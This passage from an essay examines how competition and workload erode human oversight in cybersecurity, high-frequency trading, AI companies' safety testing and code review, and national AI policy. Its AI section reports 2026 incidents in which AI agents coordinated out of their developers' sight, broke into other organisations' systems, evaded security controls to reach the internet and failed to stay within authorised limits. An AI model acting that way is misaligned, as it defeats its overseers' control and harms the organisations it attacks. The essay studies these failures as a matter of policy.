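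CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had a fault and passed this one. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover configuration files. A human approver might not have helped, since a person could easily have missed the 21st value too. Installing the file on one ordinary Windows computer would have revealed the problem.

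CrowdStrike afterwards added a check on the number of values, began to release these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft built a tool that lets computers download a repair when they can't start, and began work on letting security products run outside the core of Windows. These changes limit how far a mistake can spread and make it easier to undo, but none of them requires a person to approve each detection.

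Staged release slows an update only slightly. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them. The rest would have gone an hour without one new detection rule. Some customers might have suffered an attack in that hour that the rule would have caught, but probably very few compared with the millions of machines that crashed.

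### Which of the five conditions hold

Isolating an ordinary computer comes closest to meeting the conditions of the competitive-necessity argument. Acting within minutes can stop an intruder from spreading, an analyst may be too slow, and a mistaken isolation usually does less harm than a late one. These are good reasons to let software act before a person does. The company still keeps its oversight, because an analyst can later review and reverse the decision.

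Faster patching helps, but individual approvals don't seem to be the slow step. The harm from errors also depends on how many machines receive the patch at once. A faulty automatic patch can do little harm on one isolated test server, but could do more damage than an attacker if it goes to every computer in a company. For counterattack, the condition that errors do less harm than delay fails almost completely, because the errors harm outsiders and nobody can reliably undo them.

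A defender who falls behind can often recover. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, which suggests that many could restore their systems or live with the loss. Recovery is much harder if the attacker has destroyed the backups, and nobody can take back stolen secrets. Basic precautions still help prevent attacks. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and flaws in public-facing software.

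No authority can make criminals or hostile states slow down, but governments and large customers can set limits on defenders' automated systems. Microsoft can too, and it now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. Such a rule does little to help attackers, and it applies equally to competing security companies, so a careful company doesn't lose business by following it.

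Most companies don't compete on how quickly they respond to intrusions. A company loses no customers if a rival isolates infected laptops a minute sooner, although an attacker may prefer the slower target. Security vendors do compete on speed, and their customers often can't inspect what the vendors release. A vendor released the file that crashed 8.5 million machines, and most of the organisations that ran it had no chance to test it first.

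## Financial trading: a market that took humans out of single decisions

High-frequency trading firms use computer programs to buy and sell shares and other assets, and the programs react to price changes far faster than a person could. A firm can lose a trade by being a hundred-thousandth of a second late, whereas few companies lose business by taking an extra minute over a decision. Trading at this speed leaves no time for anyone to approve a trade, so the pressure that speed puts on human oversight isn't confined to war.

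In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions. Computers then took over in most large markets, and trading became cheaper. Most of that saving had come by the mid-2000s, when traders still measured speed in thousandths of a second. They now measure it in millionths or billionths, but the added speed has helped investors much less.

### Why a slightly faster firm takes everything

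Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. Suppose a firm offers a share at £10.01, and public news then raises its value to £10.05. The quote is now stale, so the firm sends a message to cancel it while rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the firm loses nothing and no rival gains. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival gains 4p a share, and rivals who were even slightly slower gain nothing.

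Economists call this latency arbitrage. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained in 2015 why firms can't end the contest by becoming faster. In a simplified version of their model, N equally fast firms compete. One posts a quote and the others try to take it when it goes stale. Investors who don't care about speed trade at the quote ten times for every price jump, and each pays a margin h above the share's value. A jump changes that value by J, so a firm that takes the stale quote gains J − h.

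Each firm has a 1/N chance of being first. Firms will post quotes only if this pays as well as taking them:

10h − (J − h)(N − 1)/N = (J − h)/N

This simplifies to h = J/11. Neither the number of firms nor their speed affects h. If every firm buys faster equipment, each wins as often as before and investors pay the same margin, but the firms have paid for the equipment. A firm that refuses to upgrade while the others do never wins a race.

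However, a slow firm can still post quotes. It loses J − h at every jump, because it never cancels in time, and earns 10h between jumps, so it breaks even at a margin of J/11. A firm therefore needs speed to win races but not to take part in the market, and a pension fund that trades a few times a month does not need to race at all.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they can show who won a race without showing that others were competing. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange's own data, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and including orders and cancellations that arrived too late.

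They found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

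Races made up about 22% of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Firms outside the top six took only about a fifth of the volume traded in races, but they had posted 58% of the volume that the winners took. As the model implies, slower firms stay in the market and lose to faster ones.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost to investors at roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade, and estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of London data, and give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

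Two conditions of the military argument hold more fully in trading than for almost any weapon: the faster side wins nearly every time, and a person is far too slow to compete. But no single defeat is final, because losing a race costs a firm £2 and it can enter another a minute later. The pressure to automate comes from losing thousands of these small races.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. That afternoon a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

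| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's selling program starts |
| 2:42 | The Dow Jones index of large companies is 3.9% below the previous day's close |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:46:10 | The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in the consulting firm Accenture |
| 2:47 | The Dow is 9.2% below the previous close |
| 2:47:54 | An Accenture share sells for one cent on another exchange |
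| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are almost back where they were before the plunge |

The fund's program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, according to the official report that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. But heavy trading doesn't necessarily mean there are many willing buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders at one point passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. That trading made the program sell faster, although almost nobody was adding to their holdings.

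Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. They and other short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The halt was automatic and lasted five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and prices began to recover. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) credits the halt with helping to bring buyers back. CME runs that exchange, so it isn't neutral, but an official advisory committee also thought the halt had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

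The timing makes it likely that the halt helped, though one episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. The halt gave orders time to accumulate, including orders from other programs. It didn't restore human judgement, because nobody can work out in five seconds why a market is collapsing.

A slowdown on only one exchange did less to protect Accenture's shares. The New York Stock Exchange gave a designated trader time to look for buyers, but orders could go to exchanges that were still trading automatically. There, some sell orders with no minimum price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids of as little as a cent that the bidders never expected anyone to accept. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, said in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro,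 2010) that a person would probably have stopped these trades. She also reported a disagreement about whether the slowdown in New York had driven buyers away or attracted them.

More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from what they had been moments earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000, according to the SEC's joint report with the futures regulator. The exchanges cancelled only the trades that were at least 60% off, so sales at half price stood.

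The fund had 13 minutes between starting its program and the halt. A supervisor could have stopped the sale in that time, and a price limit would have stopped it without a supervisor. A competitor's speed doesn't explain the fund's mistake, which was in choosing what to automate.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. In July 2012 it prepared its order-routing software for a new New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

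The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and told the function when to stop, but never retested the rest of the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened next.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending emails about the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading started, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares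 it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened. The account it was in had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The company also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

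The speed of automated trading made the error expensive, but people had an hour and a half before the market opened, and another 45 minutes afterward, to stop it. A check by a second technician would have taken little time and, according to the SEC, could have prevented the whole episode. Skipping the check gave Knight no advantage in trading speed, so the omission is a matter of development speed, although the SEC doesn't claim that the launch date caused it.

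### Checks before the trade

Because people can't approve each trade, firms and regulators now control trading through rules that programs must follow. The most direct control is a pre-trade limit, which rejects an order that is too large or too far from the current price. In 2010, CME already capped the size of each E-mini order and rejected buy orders priced far above the market and sell orders priced far below it.

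Even a check that takes a few millionths of a second can let a competitor trade first, so without a rule requiring it, a firm has a reason to skip it. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have such controls, which removes much of the advantage of skipping them. The rule didn't protect Knight, which had been violating it for a year. The SEC fined the company $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

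A more recent case also shows limits working only in part. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, found that its automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The automatic block did more good than the warning, which relied on a person's attention.

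A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending more. In 2010, CME had a version for some options traders that worked automatically once their trades passed a set level. European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch since 2018. Somebody still has to know when to use a manual switch, and Knight's staff lacked that knowledge.

### Halts for the whole market

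Circuit breakers stop trading for everyone after a large price move. In 2010 the American market-wide breaker required a 10% fall, so the Flash Crash didn't set it off. That June the SEC approved a five-minute pause on all American exchanges for any covered stock that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule first covered S&P 500 companies. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* reports that regulators soon extended it to about 1,000 large companies and 344 funds and banned stub quotes.

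In 2013 exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades outside a moving range and halt a stock that stays at the edge. They also lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%. The results since then have been mixed:

- On 24 August 2015 the bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Traders found it harder to price a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading.
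- In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. On two of them prices ended the day well below the level that had set it off.
- China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.
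- On 3 June 2024 a fault in the published price bands halted dozens of New York stocks, and shares in Berkshire Hathaway appeared to lose more than 99% of their value. The exchange cancelled the faulty trades.

A trading halt seems most useful when prices collapse because buy orders have temporarily run out. It can't reverse a fall that reflects bad news, and it can make matters worse if traders expect it.

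### Making small leads worthless

Deliberate delays and batch auctions target the race for speed itself. The American exchange IEX, which regulators approved in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second but updates the prices of some existing orders without delay, so those prices can change before a faster trader reaches the orders. Delaying every message equally would achieve nothing, because the fastest would still arrive first. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, found that trading costs across the market fell after IEX became an exchange. But IEX had already used the delay when it was a private trading venue, so his study measured the effect of its new status more than the effect of the delay.

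In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only orders that take existing quotes. It wasn't convinced that the plan treated traders fairly. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators around the world don't broadly agree on what to do about these races.

Frequent batch auctions would change the market more. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at one price. If news came during that interval, many firms would have time to react and would have to compete for a stale quote by offering a better price. A lead of ten millionths of a second would matter only if the news came in the last ten millionths of a second before the auction, a one in 10,000 chance.

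Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They calculated this from a market without batch auctions, and one of them, Budish, helped devise the proposal for such auctions. Some European venues run short auctions alongside continuous trading, but no large Western stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with them. Taiwan's exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. The firms that win races have good reason to oppose a change, and exchanges earn money by selling them fast connections and data.

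Batch auctions wouldn't bring human approval back either, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve a trade. They would remove the reward for extra speed, and with it the reason to cut safety checks that take a few millionths of a second.

### What a market can do and an army can't

An exchange can halt all its traders at once because every order passes through its computers, and none of them can gain by trading there during the halt. Military writers warn that nothing can halt both sides of a war in this way. A side that pauses in battle gives an opponent that doesn't pause a chance to attack.

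Trades are easier to undo than attacks, because ownership of a share is an entry in a record. Cancelling a trade can still harm someone who bought a share at a very low price and quickly sold it at a normal one, since they may lose the purchase but still have to deliver the share. Courts and insurers can handle that financial loss, unlike the deaths of the two airmen whose aircraft the Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

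The market also survived the near-collapse of one of its largest firms. Investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* records, and in July 2013 it merged with a competitor, Getco. Its customers could use other brokers in the meantime, whereas a country whose air defences fail can't switch to another supplier that morning.

These protections depend on an authority that covers every place where trading can continue. When only the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, orders moved to other exchanges, even though all the exchanges were in one country and under one regulator. That regulator, the SEC, was able to impose the same pause on all of them within weeks.

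## AI companies: what competition has done to testing and review

No American regulator decides how long an AI company must test a model before release, and none can halt every company's training at once, as the SEC can halt trading. The companies mostly write their own safety rules and publish many of them, so outsiders can see when a company loosens a published rule and what reason it gives. But most of the evidence about their conduct comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to describe cuts to testing or review as unavoidable and delayed releases as sacrifices.

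### A clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines what safeguards a dangerous model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Models that could open entirely new routes also need them during development. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

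OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions.

The third condition assumes that a second dangerous model may add little harm once the first is available. That assumption is reasonable for misuse, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already get it from the rival's model. It is a poor reason to relax precautions against a model escaping its own developer's control, because a rival's release doesn't make an escape less likely. The fourth condition stops OpenAI from lowering its standards to the rival's level. But if every company had such a clause,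 the least careful developer would determine how far the others could lower their standards.

Outsiders would know if OpenAI used the clause, because the company promised to announce doing so. Cuts to a company's testing time are harder to detect. The Decoder notes that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week with a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its unnamed sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

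OpenAI's explanation was that testing had become more efficient. In its framework, the company says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. It still has experts examine models in more depth.

Both accounts could be true. A company that releases ten small updates a year will test each for less time than it would test one big release, even if it does as much testing overall. But some problems take a long time to find, however many tests run in parallel. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. The newspaper's report is the most direct evidence that competition has shortened safety testing, though it relies on anonymous accounts from one company.

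### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one of the policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, the American government had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Third, one company might be unable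 to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND security standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against the most capable attackers. RAND called that standard "currently not possible".

Competition explains only part of this. If nobody yet knows how to meet a security standard, a company without rivals couldn't meet it either, though it could more easily wait until someone worked out how.

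The competitive reason is more explicit in the policy itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. They also report that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

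The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI adopted a clause much like it six months later.

Anthropic also kept its existing protections. It mainly gave up a commitment to build stronger ones later, including security against theft by states, which it now only recommends for the whole industry. Its old policy started from strict requirements, which it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promised a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar.

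The February change shows that Anthropic's leaders accepted a version of the competitive-necessity argument. The company had never tried pausing under the old policy to see what it would lose, so the change doesn't show that they were right. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and by the autumn it had delayed a major training run.

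### Stopping after an accident

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test in July 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The blogger thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. This was a serious failure of oversight, but it had nothing to do with reaction time, since OpenAI's staff had months to notice the messages. Whether they would have looked more carefully without competitors is unknown.

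Both OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped or delayed some of their work.

| 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | What led to it, by the company's account or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
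| September | OpenAI paused most training and testing of its most capable models | A model got round security controls and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed the next model's main training run until at least January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

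The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's announcements. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved model, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the other two decisions.

These decisions to pause count against the strongest version of the competitive-necessity argument, that no company can risk stopping while its rivals continue. But a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has legal and public-relations reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. Most of the pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies react to an accident than of how careful they are beforehand.

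GPT-6.1 Astra is a more useful case because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned launch, which shows that test results could still change the company's schedule.

### Calls to slow down

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI development. The letter asked for these tools more than for an immediate halt.

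In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make its dangers worse. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

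A chief executive risks little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, since the promise binds nobody until the others act too. Still, the support shows that several rivals were willing to say publicly that they preferred a slower race. A race model predicts such statements when competitors are stuck with a pace that none of them likes, but the statements also fit the critics' suspicion that leading companies want rules that suit them.

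### What has happened since October

Anthropic disclosed its training delay before Amodei wrote about it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic also listed as a risk that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

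On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives the delay as at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

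UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause, which made up for some of the lost time. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic said it had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

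Anthropic also introduced a trial waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up about a ninth of that time, and researchers could keep using the previous model. The direct effect on speed is therefore small, but staff have two weeks to examine a new model before using it to help build the next.

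OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each new step. OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and it asked for common standards so that companies that test for longer don't lose out. By December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently hadn't stopped for long.

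These sacrifices are self-reported, and some are hard to check. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blog also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay hadn't interrupted its sales. Rivals can't verify the dates either, so the delay does little to reassure them, and pacing depends on that reassurance in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

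The longest release delay may have come earlier. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, Anthropic gave up part of its lead in the same year that it dropped its pledge to pause, and remained one of the leading developers.

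thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also reads Amodei as conceding that a company can encourage better practice across the industry from second place. That would weaken the reason Anthropic gave in February, when it argued that falling behind would cost it its ability to do safety research.

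Some forecasters think the delays are much too short to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, a company could manage every pause it has taken so far and still be unable to slow down for long enough. The 2026 record can't settle whether a company could do so, because it contains no pause longer than a few months.

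### How review falls behind without an enemy

Oversight can also weaken after a company starts using AI, for example when agents write software faster than people can read it. Amodei claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code it added in May 2026. Both claims come from Anthropic, and neither shows how much of the code a person checked.

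The most detailed outside evidence comes from a different kind of company, a medium-sized maker of business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records the company shared on 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it.

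The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company had also grown, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures give roughly the following:

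| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People at this company did more than twice as much reviewing as before, but nine times as many changes went through without human review. Much of the extra reviewing was also cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated review expanded to fill the gap, from about 19% of changes to 84%.

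This can happen without a competitor or a deadline. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. AI then cuts the writing to two hours, but the review still takes an hour.

| Changes from 42 hours of work | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every change reviewed | 6 | 14 |
| No change reviewed | 7 | 21 |
| Extra output from dropping review | 17% | 50% |

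A team that keeps reviewing everything still more than doubles its output. But review used to take a seventh of the team's time and now takes a third, so a manager who wants more changes will naturally look to save time there. This temptation grows because writing takes less time, even if no competitor has sped up.

A pull request can wait a week for review with no harm beyond the delay, so a software team doesn't face the kind of deadline that an incoming missile imposes on a ship's crew. The team can also move people from writing code to reviewing it, since AI has freed up their time. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of this, but its target counted only finished pull requests, so the number its managers watched didn't reflect a drop in review.

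Quality didn't obviously fall as human review declined. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, including some that appear only much later. Their review figures come from one company with no comparison group, so they can't prove what caused the decline in review.

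### Approving and interrupting agents

Besides writing code, agents run programs, change files and use other software, and many tools ask the user to approve each action. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

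Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work an agent does after one instruction. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step (in military terms, being "in the loop") to watching and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but the figures don't show how closely users watched the other 91% of turns. An agent may work for half an hour while its user is at lunch. The user could have reviewed each action, so any loss of oversight comes from not looking. The gunner on a warship loses oversight even when he watches closely.

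The comparison between new and experienced users may also be skewed, because people who dislike handing work to an agent could give up after a few sessions, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. The data come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits if customers believe they can safely let it work unsupervised.

### Telling competition from its rivals

Competition may lead companies to test and review less, but so may a desire to save money, the tedium of approving things, trust that an AI system has earned, or having too much to read. The evidence for each cause should differ.

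| Cause | Where testing or review should fall most |
|---|---|
| Competition | Just after a close rival's launch |
| Cost | Where reviewers' time is most expensive, with or without rivals |
| Trust or convenience | Among people who have used a system longest |
| Volume | Wherever work outruns reviewers, whoever wrote it |

The software company fits the last row well. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that a person was about as likely to review a pull request whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. If misplaced trust in AI were the main cause, reviewers should have skipped the AI-written ones more often. Pressure from the chief technology officer's target also explains less than one might expect, because output rose only about 10% after the announcement itself and most of the remaining increase followed each developer's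 own use of AI.

Open-source software, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use, allows a rough comparison because it is generally written under less commercial pressure than AI companies face. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little previous stake in a project were accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from its core members. Most of these projects were in no immediate danger of losing a market, but many small projects have only one active maintainer, so there may have been no one else to review the changes.

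A larger sample suggests that individual habits matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, both before and after coding agents appeared. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The rate was lowest, under 30%, for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents at once. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work even in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

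All this evidence concerns ordinary code review, where the case for competition as the main cause is weak. Competition may still matter for safety testing before a release. The Financial Times' sources named it directly in that context, and OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote provisions about rivals' behaviour into their rules. Competition may also act indirectly, if a company sets an output target because it fears its rivals are already using AI to produce more.

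To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each model was ready, when testers got access, what testers asked for more time to do, and when the model was released. Companies don't usually publish this information. With it, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch, though they would have to allow for companies that release models at the same time of year anyway.

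A compulsory wait for every developer would better show whether competition shortens testing. Amodei has asked Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. Companies would not have to fear being overtaken during that time, so if competition is what shortens testing, they should use the extra weeks to test more. If they leave the models idle instead, then cost or a lack of interest was limiting testing.

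## Rivalry between states: national AI policy and the fear of falling behind

A government could impose the waiting period that Amodei wants on every AI company in its own country, but not on companies in a rival state. Some politicians conclude that slowing down is too dangerous, because the country that leads in AI may also gain a lasting military advantage. The stakes could be as high as in a war, but the deadlines are much longer, and governments have months to test a system or negotiate with each other.

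### A wartime pace in peacetime

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, adopted an AI strategy that Hegseth wrote as a memo to senior leaders and commanders. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth didn't define the word or estimate either risk. The surrounding sentences are about learning and adopting new systems, so the trade-off concerns development speed.

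Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must also report how fast seven flagship projects deploy their systems. One of these projects is developing AI agents to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the attack itself.

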